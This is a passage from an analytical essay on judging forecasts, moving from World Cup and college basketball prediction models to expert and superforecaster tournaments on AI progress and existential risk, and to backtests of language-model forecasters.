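Michigan beat UConn 69–63 in the 2026 final, according to the Associated Press' *Michigan muscles its way to program's 2nd NCAA basketball title, beating UConn* (2026). Michigan was among FanSided's 11 teams and FOX's nine, and it met both rules that Gasaway compared. Supporters of each rule could count the result as a success, but the result gives no reason to prefer one rule over another, because Michigan satisfied them all.

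### Three World Cup winners in a row

The German strategist Joachim Klement, of the investment bank Panmure Liberum, built a World Cup model in 2014 to show how unreliable economic models are. He used it to pick Germany, who won. He then correctly picked France in 2018 and Argentina in 2022. Klement (2026) describes the first success as unwelcome.

Klement's model uses a country's income per person, population, average temperature, FIFA ranking points, and whether it is the host. All but the ranking points come from a 2002 study of why some countries do better than others at football. Income helps only up to a point, perhaps because children in rich countries prefer other pastimes, and the best temperature is about 14°C. Klement reports that the model explains about 55% of the variation in countries' success at World Cups, and attributes the rest to luck. The 55% measures how well the model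 fits the results, not how often it would pick the champion.

Klement picked the Netherlands to win in 2026, when the prediction market Polymarket gave them a 3% chance. He considered France and Spain the two best teams in the world, but his published bracket had the Netherlands beat France through an own goal and Spain on penalties. The model decides each match partly by chance. These details suggest that the bracket shows one simulated tournament. If so, another run could easily have produced a different champion, and the three earlier picks may also have depended on which run he published.

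The Netherlands lost to Morocco on penalties in the round of 32 (Newsday, 2026). A few hours earlier, Brazil had beaten Japan in a match Klement expected Japan to win. BioBioChile's *Matemático que acertó últimos 3 campeones perdió su racha en Mundial 2026* (2026) presented this as the end of a mathematician's streak of three correctly predicted champions.

Klement made all his picks in advance, so leakage and adjustment after the fact can't explain the streak. But if many people made picks, his may just have been the lucky ones. That is more likely the more models there were and the easier the winners were to guess.

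A model that picked at random from 32 teams would get three winners in a row once in 32,768 attempts. But hardly anyone picks a weak team such as Honduras. In 2014, the bookmaker Ladbrokes offered 11/2 on Germany, or about 13% after removing the bookmaker's margin. If France and Argentina were about as likely to win before their tournaments, and each model picks teams roughly in proportion to the odds, then a model without special skill has about a 1 in 8 chance of picking the winner each time. Even that may be low for 2018. Business Insider's *Big banks like Goldman Sachs spectacularly failed to predict the World Cup* found that one of five major banks, Nomura, had correctly picked France.

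The table gives the chance that at least one model gets three winners in a row, if the models are independent.

| Chance of picking each winner | One model | Any of 100 | Any of 300 | Any of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 32 | 1 in 32,768 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 3% |
| 1 in 8 | 1 in 512 | 18% | 44% | 86% |
| 1 in 5 | 1 in 125 | 55% | 91% | over 99.9% |

If 300 models each have a 1 in 8 chance of picking the winner of a tournament, the chance that at least one will match Klement's record is close to 50%. Real models share data and often pick the same favourite, which lowers the chance. If the 300 models were equivalent to only 50 independent ones, it would be 9%. But 300 may be too low a count, since banks, universities, newspapers and amateurs all make picks. A column on Advisor Perspectives (2026) compares Klement to Paul the octopus, who correctly predicted all seven of Germany's matches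 in 2010. If Paul chose between two teams each time and no match could end in a draw, his chance of getting all seven right by guessing was 1 in 128.

Klement may still have skill. Suppose one model in 300 is exceptional and picks the winner half the time, while the others do so one time in eight. Three correct picks are 64 times as likely from the exceptional model, so they raise the probability that Klement's model is exceptional from 0.3% to 18%. The failure in 2026 then lowers it to 11%. Under these assumptions, the streak was evidence of skill, but luck was the more likely explanation both before and after the miss.

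Klement compared his record to a coin coming up heads several times in a row and told readers not to bet on his pick. He also jokingly listed excuses that forecasters use when they are wrong, including that nobody should judge them on a single forecast. Statistically, that is a fair point, and it applies nearly as well to three forecasts.

### Goldman Sachs and the favourite

Goldman Sachs appears to have a much worse record. According to Advisor Perspectives, the bank picked Brazil as favourite at all three World Cups whose winners Klement predicted correctly. But the bank publishes a probability for each team, so people can judge whether those probabilities were reasonable as well as whether the favourite won.

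Goldman Sachs' *The World Cup and Economics 2014* (2014) describes a model built on about 14,000 competitive international matches since 1960. It predicts how many goals each side will score, mainly from the difference in their Elo ratings, which rise and fall with results. Recent goals scored and conceded also count, as does playing at home. The model treats goals as following a *Poisson distribution*, the standard distribution for counts of events that happen at a steady average rate. If a team's expected number of goals is λ, the probability that it scores exactly k is:

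P(k) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) / k!

The analysts then simulated the tournament 100,000 times and counted how often each team won.

This kind of model shows why even a very good team is unlikely to win the World Cup. Suppose a team can expect to score 1.8 goals and concede 0.9 in every match, whoever the opponent is. It will win 59% of its matches, draw 23% and lose 18%. If it wins half of its penalty shoot-outs, it has a 70% chance of surviving each knockout round. That gives it a 24% chance of winning four in a row, as a champion had to do up to 2022. In 2026, FIFA expanded the tournament from 32 to 48 teams and added a fifth knockout round, which would reduce the chance to 17%.

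Goldman gave Brazil a 48.5% chance of winning the 2014 World Cup, while Ladbrokes' odds implied 25%, or about 21% without the bookmaker's margin. Germany, which Goldman had given an 11.4% chance, beat Brazil 7–1 in the semi-final and won the title. For 2018, Goldman Sachs (2018) added data on individual players, "200,000 probability trees, and 1 million simulations", and gave Brazil a chance of about 18%. Brazil lost in the quarter-finals, and France, Goldman's second favourite, won the tournament.

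Gulf News' *Big data couldn't get the World Cup results right* (2018) argued that the more elaborate model had, if anything, done worse than the earlier one, since three of the four expected semi-finalists reached that stage in 2014 and only one did in 2018. Overfitting could explain the drop, but so could luck, because each tournament has only four semi-final places.

In 2026, the bank made Spain the favourite at 26%, ahead of France at 19% and Argentina at 14%, and expected Spain to beat Argentina in the final. Spain beat Argentina 1–0 in the final after extra time, as PBS News reported in *Spain wins the World Cup by beating Argentina 1-0* (2026).

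The 2018 forecast gave Brazil an 18% chance of winning, so Brazil's defeat was the more likely result. The 2026 forecast gave Spain a 26% chance, so the bank's pick was correct only because an outcome it considered unlikely happened. A perfectly calibrated forecaster whose favourites always have a 26% chance will pick the wrong champion about three times in four.

The bank's stated probabilities for its favourites in 2014, 2018 and 2026 add up to 0.93, so if they were correct, it should have expected about one of those teams to become champion, and one did. Three cases are too few to show that the bank was well calibrated, because the same result is also compatible with very different probabilities.

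Comparing Goldman's model with others doesn't settle the matter either. The University of Innsbruck (2026) and its partners also made Spain the favourite, at 14.5%. Spain's win was 1.8 times as likely under Goldman's 26% forecast, so someone who had thought the two models equally good should now favour Goldman's by 64% to 36%. It would take about 85 World Cups, or 340 years, to distinguish a 26% chance from a 14.5% chance by counting how often the favourite won, using a 5% significance test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. One Spanish victory also does little to discredit the model publicised by the University of Portsmouth (2026), which favoured England at 15.9%. The engineering professor Jacek Dmochowski told Bacon in *Think you know who’s going to win the World Cup?* (2026) that it is "impossible to know who was right".

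Predicting matches would test a model faster than predicting champions. The 2014 tournament had 64 matches, and a model that gives a probability for each can be scored on all of them. Klement's note also gives each of 48 teams a probability of finishing in the top two of its group, and these probabilities are a better test of his model than his choice of champion.

A large database doesn't protect every part of a model from overfitting. According to The Star's *Spain favorites to win World Cup, Goldman model shows* (2026), the 2026 model used nearly 20,000 matches since 1978, but it marked Argentina down for a "winner's slump", the tendency of defending champions to do badly at the next World Cup. That adjustment rests on only about a dozen title defenses since 1978. The other 19,900 or so matches can help estimate the value of a higher Elo rating, but they contain no information about how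 champions defend a title. Argentina then reached the final, which doesn't refute the slump but is a large change to such a small sample.

### A contest scored on 63 games

In early 2014, Kaggle, a website that hosts modelling contests, offered $15,000 for the best forecasts of that year's college basketball tournament. Entrants had to give a probability for each of the 2,278 possible pairings of the 68 teams. Kaggle scored the forecasts by their log loss on the 63 games that counted. It received 433 entries from 248 teams of forecasters, each of which could enter twice and be ranked on its better entry.

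The winners, Michael Lopez and Gregory Matthews, combined two simple models. One used only the Las Vegas point spread, the number of points by which bookmakers expect the favourite to win. They fitted a *logistic regression*, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, to 65,043 games from 12 seasons:

Probability of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b × spread)))

The model has only two numbers to adjust, a and b, so it could hardly overfit this many games. Bookmakers had published spreads for only the first 32 tournament games, so Lopez and Matthews estimated the rest from that season's results.

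Their other model predicted each game from Pomeroy's ratings of both teams' adjusted offence and defence, and from whether the court was neutral. They fitted several versions to games played before March 1 in 11 past seasons and tested them on later games in those seasons. With raw offence and defence figures, the log loss was 0.538. Adjusting the figures for the quality of opponents reduced it to 0.487, a large improvement that came from better data.

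More complicated versions did no better. Lopez and Matthews let the variables interact, so that, for example, a strong offence might count for more against a weak defence. The version with all interactions among up to three of nine variables had 130 parameters instead of six, and its log loss was 0.493. It could fit everything the simpler model could, so its worse results on the later games came from also fitting noise in the earlier ones. This overfitting did little harm because there were tens of thousands of games.

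The test had the same flaw as the champions' rule. Pomeroy's ratings for past seasons included the tournament, so they contained information about the games that Lopez and Matthews were using them to predict. Lopez and Matthews expected this leakage to have a small effect, since teams play many more games before the tournament than in it. But when they looked for the mix of models that would have done best in the tournaments from 2008 to 2013, the mix they found gave 69% of the weight to the ratings model, which may have been partly because of the leakage.

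Lopez and Matthews hedged with their two entries. One gave 75% of the weight to the ratings model and 25% to the point spreads, and the other did the reverse. For the 2014 forecasts themselves, they used ratings from just before the tournament. The entry that relied more on ratings won with a log loss of 0.530, and the other would have come fourth with 0.541. Predicting 50% for every game would have scored 0.693. Leakage had therefore not ruined the ratings model, although Lopez and Matthews could not have known this beforehand.

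They then estimated how lucky they had been, which contest winners seldom do. Kaggle's organiser gave them all 433 entries. They treated one set of probabilities as the truth, simulated the tournament 10,000 times, and scored every entry each time. They did this for several sets of probabilities. The table shows how their winning entry did in the simulations.

| Probabilities treated as true | Came first | In the top ten | Median place |
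|---|---|---|---|
| Those in the winning entry | 12% | 44% | 14th |
| Those in their other entry | 2.2% | 21% | 53rd |
| Median of the ten best entries | 1.9% | 12% | 92nd |
| Median of all entries | 0.6% | 5% | 146th |
| 50% for every game | 0% | under 0.01% | 226th |

Even if their entry had contained the exact win probability for every game, it would have won the contest only 12% of the time in simulations. It would have finished outside the top ten more than half the time, and 164th or worse in 2.5% of simulations. An entry chosen at random has a 1 in 433 chance of winning, so exact probabilities would have multiplied their chance by about 50. On the more modest assumption that the true probabilities were closer to the median of the ten best entries, their chance was about eight times that of a random entry.

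In 10,000 simulations run on the assumption that the winning entry was exactly right, 336 different entries came first at least once, and several hundred of these were less accurate than the winning entry. About a fifth of the field had practically no chance. Scoring forecasts on 63 games is much better than scoring them only on the champion, but it cannot reliably identify the best of hundreds of forecasters.

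Checking how contest winners do in later years is a weak test of whether they won by skill. In contests like the one in 2014, a forecaster who knew the true probabilities every year would win twice in a row only 1.4% of the time, and would need six more contests to have a better than even chance of winning again. If a winner misses the top ten the next year, that is only slight evidence that the win was luck, because even this forecaster would miss it 56% of the time. A return to the top ten would be stronger evidence of skill, because it would happen 44% of the time for this forecaster and 2.3% of the time for a random entry, a ratio of 19 to 1.

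Results over one tournament also depend heavily on the scoring method. *Wages of wins* (Zimmermann, 2017) tested three models on a 67-game college tournament by calculating what a $100 bet on each prediction would have won or lost. A simplified version of Pomeroy's method picked 47 winners and lost $231. Another model picked 46 and made $294. The less accurate model finished $525 ahead of the other because it had correctly picked five underdogs, on which bookmakers pay more, and the other had picked none. Five games were so even that bookmakers named no favourite. Someone who bet on the favourites and tossed a coin for those five games could have finished anywhere between a $470 loss and a $485 gain.

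### How far the comparison with AI goes

Evaluators of AI models can easily make the same mistakes. If they set a benchmark threshold just below the score of the weakest model known to be dangerous, they are doing what TeamRankings did when it set its cut-off at Louisville's rank. They might also re-test old models with better tools after learning what those models can do, and then use the new scores to show that the benchmark would have given a warning. In that case hindsight affects the scores, much as the tournament results affected Pomeroy's ratings. If several hundred people make predictions about AI, a few will have impressive streaks, but luck may be enough to explain them.

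Sports forecasters have far more data than AI risk forecasters. A tournament is a series of matches, so Goldman's analysts can use 20,000 matches to calculate each team's chance of winning the title, without having to work out what champions have in common. Lopez and Matthews likewise used 65,043 games to predict 63. Someone estimating the probability of an AI-assisted biological attack can also divide it into steps, such as finding a willing attacker, making the pathogen and releasing it, but has no record of thousands of attempts at each step from which to estimate the probabilities or check whether multiplying them gives the right answer.

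Sports also have fairly stable rules. Next year's college tournament will probably be much like last year's. When a format changes, as it did at the 2026 World Cup, the organisers announce it years in advance and forecasters can work out the consequences. AI developers change what their models can do from one release to the next, often in ways that earlier tests were not designed to measure.

Michigan's 69–63 win is not in dispute, but even well-informed people disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold. A warning about an AI model may also prevent the harm that would have confirmed it, while a forecast has no effect on a basketball game. Sports modellers can test their forecasts against bookmakers' odds, which are a strong benchmark and exist for almost every game. No market has a long record of pricing AI catastrophes correctly.

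In one respect, sport may make prediction look harder than it is for AI. Small accidents decide close games, and nobody can replay the 2018 quarter-final to see how often Brazil would have lost. Evaluators can give a model the same task a thousand times and measure its success rate precisely, although the result describes only that model and the next model is a new case. If a capability depends strongly on something measurable, such as the computing power used in training, a few models may be enough to reveal the pattern.

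## Forecasting tournaments on AI progress and AI risk

Forecasting tournaments on AI work much like Kaggle's basketball contest, except that the most important questions, such as whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, won't resolve in time for the scores to be useful. Organisers therefore add short-run questions, hoping that people who forecast these well also have better judgement about the long-run ones.

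### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest test of that hope so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. Its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, reports 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. Superforecasters are people who had excelled in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within two years. The experts worked on AI, biological or nuclear risks, or on existential risk in general.

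*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants made forecasts alone, discussed them with people of their own type, and then debated with the other type before submitting final individual forecasts. Most spent dozens of hours on it. Because a bet on extinction can't be paid out, the organisers offered bonuses for writing persuasive arguments and correctly predicting other participants' forecasts.

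The debates changed few minds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, meaning an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, with median estimates of extinction risk of 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions too distant for the outcome ever to prove them wrong.

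Recruitment may also explain part of the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the announcement noted that 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. The experts' 3% therefore comes from an unusual and self-selected group.

### Four surprises with a common cause

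By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. (*The Returns to Science* counts only 59 questions, probably because many of the 172 differ only in date.) The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
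|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exam) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, superforecasters more than experts. If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the two groups' probabilities, and the evidence would favour the experts by 65 to 1. But all four depend on how quickly a few companies improved their language models after 2022, and two of them measure mathematical problem-solving. Anyone who underestimated the general pace would have missed all four. If errors on these questions correlate at 0.8, the four are equivalent to about 1.2 independent questions, and the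 ratio falls to roughly 3 to 1.

The experts may have led on the AI questions because they understood AI better, or because they were more optimistic about technology in general. They also expected faster progress than superforecasters on the climate questions, where they were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

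Experts did worse than forecasters in an earlier pair of contests. In mid-2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, had professional forecasters predict progress on MATH and MMLU. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts that they badly underestimated it, and that forecasters in a follow-up contest for 2023 were again too low. Experts' predictions for 2023 were lower still. Experts did better than forecasters in the XPT, partly on the same benchmarks, so these contests are a poor basis for a general rule about which group to believe.

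Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Predicting no change would have worked very badly for the AI benchmarks, so a good overall score is weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI.

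The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat trend extrapolation. Taking the median cancels errors that fall in opposite directions, but not errors that most people share, such as expecting language models to improve slowly.

### Accuracy and beliefs about risk

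The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of existential risk. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Skill at short-run questions may not transfer to long-run ones, or 38 questions may be too few to identify the skilled forecasters.

A rough calculation shows how much the second reading could explain. With 169 people, the measured correlation will usually fall between −0.15 and 0.15 if the true correlation is zero. Correlations near zero therefore rule out a strong relationship between people's scores and their beliefs about risk. But a score is a noisy measure of skill. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between people. Noise in the scores shrinks the true correlation, multiplying it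 by the square root of the reliability.

Suppose that a person's relative scores on any two questions correlate at ρ. The reliability of a score on N questions is then:

Reliability = Nρ / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If ρ = 0.01, the reliability for 38 questions is 0.28, and a true correlation of 0.29 would appear as 0.15, which the tournament could fail to detect. If ρ = 0.05, the reliability is 0.67, and the tournament could miss only true correlations up to about 0.19. These figures are optimistic because the questions overlap. The organisers could estimate the reliability by splitting the questions into two unrelated halves and checking whether the same people did well on both. Until then, the result is evidence against a strong link between skill and belief but is compatible with a modest one.

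Even a precisely estimated correlation of zero would not show that skill fails to transfer. If skill transfers well and the true risk lies near the middle of the participants' estimates, the best forecasters would cluster around the middle while the others scattered on both sides, and the two groups could have the same average. To detect this, the institute would have to compare the spread of the two groups' estimates as well as their averages.

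A more basic problem with the test is that the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range. If two people give the same answer to every short-run question, no number of such questions can show which of them is right about 2100. Adding another hundred questions of the same kind would mostly give a more precise estimate of a near-zero difference in accuracy between the two groups.

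As a substitute for outcomes, the tournament measured how well participants predicted other people's forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of every existential risk, and the institute is studying whether this ability is an early sign of accuracy. The measure may partly reward people for holding common opinions, because people tend to assume that others think as they do, which helps those near the median guess where it is. Karger and colleagues report that strong believers in AI risk overestimated how worried the others were, which is consistent with this explanation.

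### A panel with monthly questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 and will run until 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) presents it as a way to map what experts and the public believe about AI and why. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Panelists answer new questions each month and explain their reasoning. The first three rounds produced 1.7 million words of explanation.

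Most of LEAP's questions are still open, but some forecasts have already proved too low. The table combines the institute's results with those in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, compared its forecasts and his own with what happened.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test, in 2026 | 14% (median expert) | At least 33%, soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
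| Longest software task that a model completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | About 4% (most panellists) | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts were higher than most but still often too low. He expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% by September 2026.

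These early results overstate how one-sided the errors are. If a forecast for December 2026 is too low, progress may pass it in May and reveal the error, but nobody can be sure that a forecast is too high until December has passed. The first forecasts to fail will therefore mostly be underestimates, even if the panel errs equally in both directions. For example, Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for revenue at the leading companies may turn out to be too high, but it does not yet count as a miss. A fair test would wait until every question with the same deadline has resolved.

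The programming result is also less precise than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, which the median expert had forecast for the end of 2030. A reader pointed out that the test set had 15 problems, so the model had solved five. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar problems runs from 12% to 62%. The forecasts were also for the best score by any model, which favours lucky scores. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, so luck is unlikely to explain all of the experts' underestimate.

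How bad a forecasting miss looks can depend on the question's deadline. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics. The median answer for 2040 was 60%. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds up, a 60% forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16, even though the event came 14 years before the deadline. Todd's own forecast, a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027, would get a very poor score of 0.86. The two forecasts may reflect similar expectations about mathematics, but the error is visible only in the score for the shorter deadline.

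Steinhardt's contests, the XPT and LEAP all found that forecasters underestimated AI progress, but they cover the same few years of rapid progress and share some benchmarks. They therefore provide fewer than three independent pieces of evidence for adjusting every forecast upwards. Todd's more specific correction is that what AI company leaders expected within six months typically took six to 18. This rule was fitted to past predictions, allows a threefold range of times, and leaves room to choose among the leaders' many predictions. Only a test on predictions whose outcomes are not yet known could show whether it works.

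LEAP also shows how a question's wording can change what its answers mean. The institute first reported that experts gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would, for example, outperform any human software engineer. But the survey had asked what share of the panel would choose that scenario as the best match to reality in 2030. Someone who expects 30% of panellists to choose a scenario should answer 30%, whether they are 99% sure of that share or barely more than half sure. The institute corrected its report after readers noticed the error.

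In spring 2026, the panel again answered its first question, how much AI will affect society by 2040, on a scale up to 10 where credit cards rank as 7, electricity as 8 and agriculture as 9. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the average estimate rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Superforecasters had been more sceptical than experts about progress on AI benchmarks in the XPT, but they now gave an earlier date for AI that can complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time (2028, against the experts' 2030). These revisions show that panellists respond to evidence, but later results will have to show whether they have moved far enough.

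### Biological risk and conditional forecasts

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts and superforecasters to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimated 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most experts did not expect AI models to do this before 2030, but the institute reports that they already had by early 2025.

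A *conditional forecast* like this one predicts when a condition will be met and what harm would follow. The experts were wrong about when AI would meet the condition, but their forecast of the harm is much harder to check. About 250 years without such an epidemic would be needed to favour an annual risk of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by 20 to 1. An epidemic next year would favour the higher figure by only 5 to 1, and investigators might never establish whether AI had played a part. Better safeguards adopted in response to the warning would invalidate the test.

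The 1.5% is also harder to interpret because the condition was met earlier than the experts expected. Those who expected it to be met only in the 2030s may have pictured a model that was also good at planning and at guiding a beginner through months of work. The model that met it in 2025 might have matched the virologists on the test without those abilities, in which case 1.5% would be too high. The experts may also have pictured the stronger safeguards of a later decade, which would make 1.5% too low. Their mistake about timing is therefore not by itself a reason to raise or lower their estimate of harm.

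### Whether unvalidated probabilities should guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on such estimates. They say a trustworthy probability needs either a record of similar events or a well-tested theory, and human extinction caused by AI has neither. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and no track record can show whose judgement about such a rare or unique event is good.

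Short-run accuracy in the XPT did not favour either side on existential risk, and the institute concludes that the tournament provides limited evidence so far about whose long-term estimates are most credible. Estimates can also depend heavily on how a question is worded. When the institute asked members of the public for extinction risks as odds ("1 in ...") instead of percentages, their estimates were six orders of magnitude lower. An institute employee, replying to a commenter in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a tenfold effect would be larger than the gap between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI extinction, which is a factor of about eight.

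Defenders of these forecasts can answer that policymakers cannot avoid judging the risk, because anyone deciding whether to pay for a precaution acts as if the risk were above or below some level. Suppose a precaution would eliminate the risk and costs a thousandth as much as the harm. It is worth buying if the risk exceeds 0.1%, and the median forecasts of experts and superforecasters are both above that threshold. If it costs a hundredth as much, the threshold is 1%, and only the experts' median forecast is above it.

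The objection therefore matters most when a policy depends on choosing between the two estimates, and less when both lead to the same decision, provided the true risk isn't far outside the range between them. *The Returns to Science* examines whether new technological dangers could outweigh the benefits of faster research, and the answer can depend heavily on which forecasters are used. The paper uses the XPT forecasts but notes that they may be wrong.

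Sarma and colleagues reply differently, arguing that governments could use AI forecasts to identify futures that are plausible, serious and poorly prepared for, much as defence planners prepare for contingencies without agreeing on how likely they are. They add that an official would learn little from even a reliable 20% estimate about whether a particular policy would lower the risk, so forecasters should estimate the risk under each policy being considered. This makes forecasts more useful, but Sarma and colleagues concede a good deal to Narayanan and Kapoor, since planners no longer depend on the number being right. It also creates a new validation problem, because only one of the policies will happen and the forecasts for the others will never resolve.

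One reader of the LEAP announcement doubted that experts were calibrated well enough to give informative timelines, and asked the institute to focus on why they disagreed. A project member replied that the two tasks are closely related, because a good numerical question identifies which facts would change people's minds. On that view, an unvalidated probability is still worth recording because it is a precise statement of what someone believes and a starting point for finding testable questions.

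### Scoring milestones instead

The Forecasting Research Institute made the most direct attempt to find such questions. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to look for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their beliefs about the risk. The concerned participants gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%.

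Even a well-chosen milestone may do little to resolve the disagreement. Suppose both sides agree that a milestone has an 80% chance of occurring by 2030 if AI is going to cause a catastrophe, and a 40% chance if it isn't. If the milestone occurs, both sides should double their odds of catastrophe. The sceptics move from 0.12% to 0.24% and the concerned group from 20% to 33%, so the gap between them in percentage points grows. The result is also only weak evidence about which side was right. The concerned group should have given the milestone a 48% chance and the sceptics 40%, so its occurrence favours the concerned group by only 1.2 to 1.

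Several milestones together could provide much stronger evidence. If seven of this kind all occurred, they would favour the concerned group by 23 to 1, provided they were independent of one another apart from their link to catastrophe. AI milestones are rarely independent in this way, as the four benchmark surprises show. The calculation also relies on both sides accepting the 80% and 40%, which are unvalidated judgements about how catastrophes come about. A sceptic who thinks the milestone is equally likely with or without a catastrophe has no reason to change their mind when it occurs.

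Economists face a similar difficulty in measuring the long-run effects of a policy. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarises a talk by the economist Susan Athey, who explained that education researchers can't wait ten years to see what pupils will earn, so they look for short-run measures that predict earnings. Researchers can test such a measure on earlier pupils whose earnings are already known. They can't test whether AI milestones predict catastrophe in the same way, because they have no earlier group of civilisations to study. Athey also warned that improving a short-run measure can sometimes make the long-run outcome worse, which could happen if an AI company trains its models to pass a safety milestone.

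Milestones are more useful for testing claims about the speed of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described month by month how AI might advance to superintelligence, with many measurable predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and by July 2026 their preliminary figure was 75%. *AI 2027* therefore predicted faster progress than occurred on average, whereas most of LEAP's early results showed forecasters underestimating the pace.

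The estimate depends on how they combined the predictions. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They explained why they preferred the categories, but the choice would be more trustworthy if they had made it before seeing the results. The grade also covers only the early part of the scenario. If progress had continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the rapid advance to superintelligence that *AI 2027* placed in 2027 would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029. A good score on the 2025 benchmarks is weak evidence that such an advance will happen at all.

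The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. A yes would favour the experts by a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1. Either result would be stronger evidence of how fast AI had advanced than of how dangerous it was.

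## Leaked and reused test sets, and what live tests show

Researchers can fairly test human forecasters only on future events, because people remember the past. They often test AI systems on past events instead, which is called a backtest, and try to keep the answers from the model. Later live tests of the same kind of system show how far to trust the backtest.

### Backtests and live results

Phan, Khoja and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*, reported that their system matched a human crowd on 177 resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Its Brier score was 0.0934, against the crowd's 0.0952 (lower is better). Danny Halawi, who had built a similar system, tested the claim on another set of questions and found that it did not hold. The system's small lead on the Metaculus questions also depended on a correction that Phan and colleagues applied to the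 system but not to the crowd. Without the correction, the system scored 0.0999, which was worse than the crowd's score.

The correction, Platt scaling, moves probabilities away from 50%, because language models tend to hedge. In its simplest form it multiplies the log odds by a constant d:

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = d × ln(p / (1 − p))

With d = √3, a forecast of 70% becomes 81%. Researchers who choose d after seeing the outcomes are fitting one more parameter to those outcomes.

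Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, avoided this by taking √3 from earlier work. Their system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, has ten agents that search the news separately and a supervising model that looks up facts they disagree on. They backtested it on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a regularly renewed test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. One question was whether people would widely blame an AI cyberattack for a billion-dollar infrastructure disaster before 2025. In August 2025 they also ran the system live on open prediction markets, 64 of which closed by August 26.

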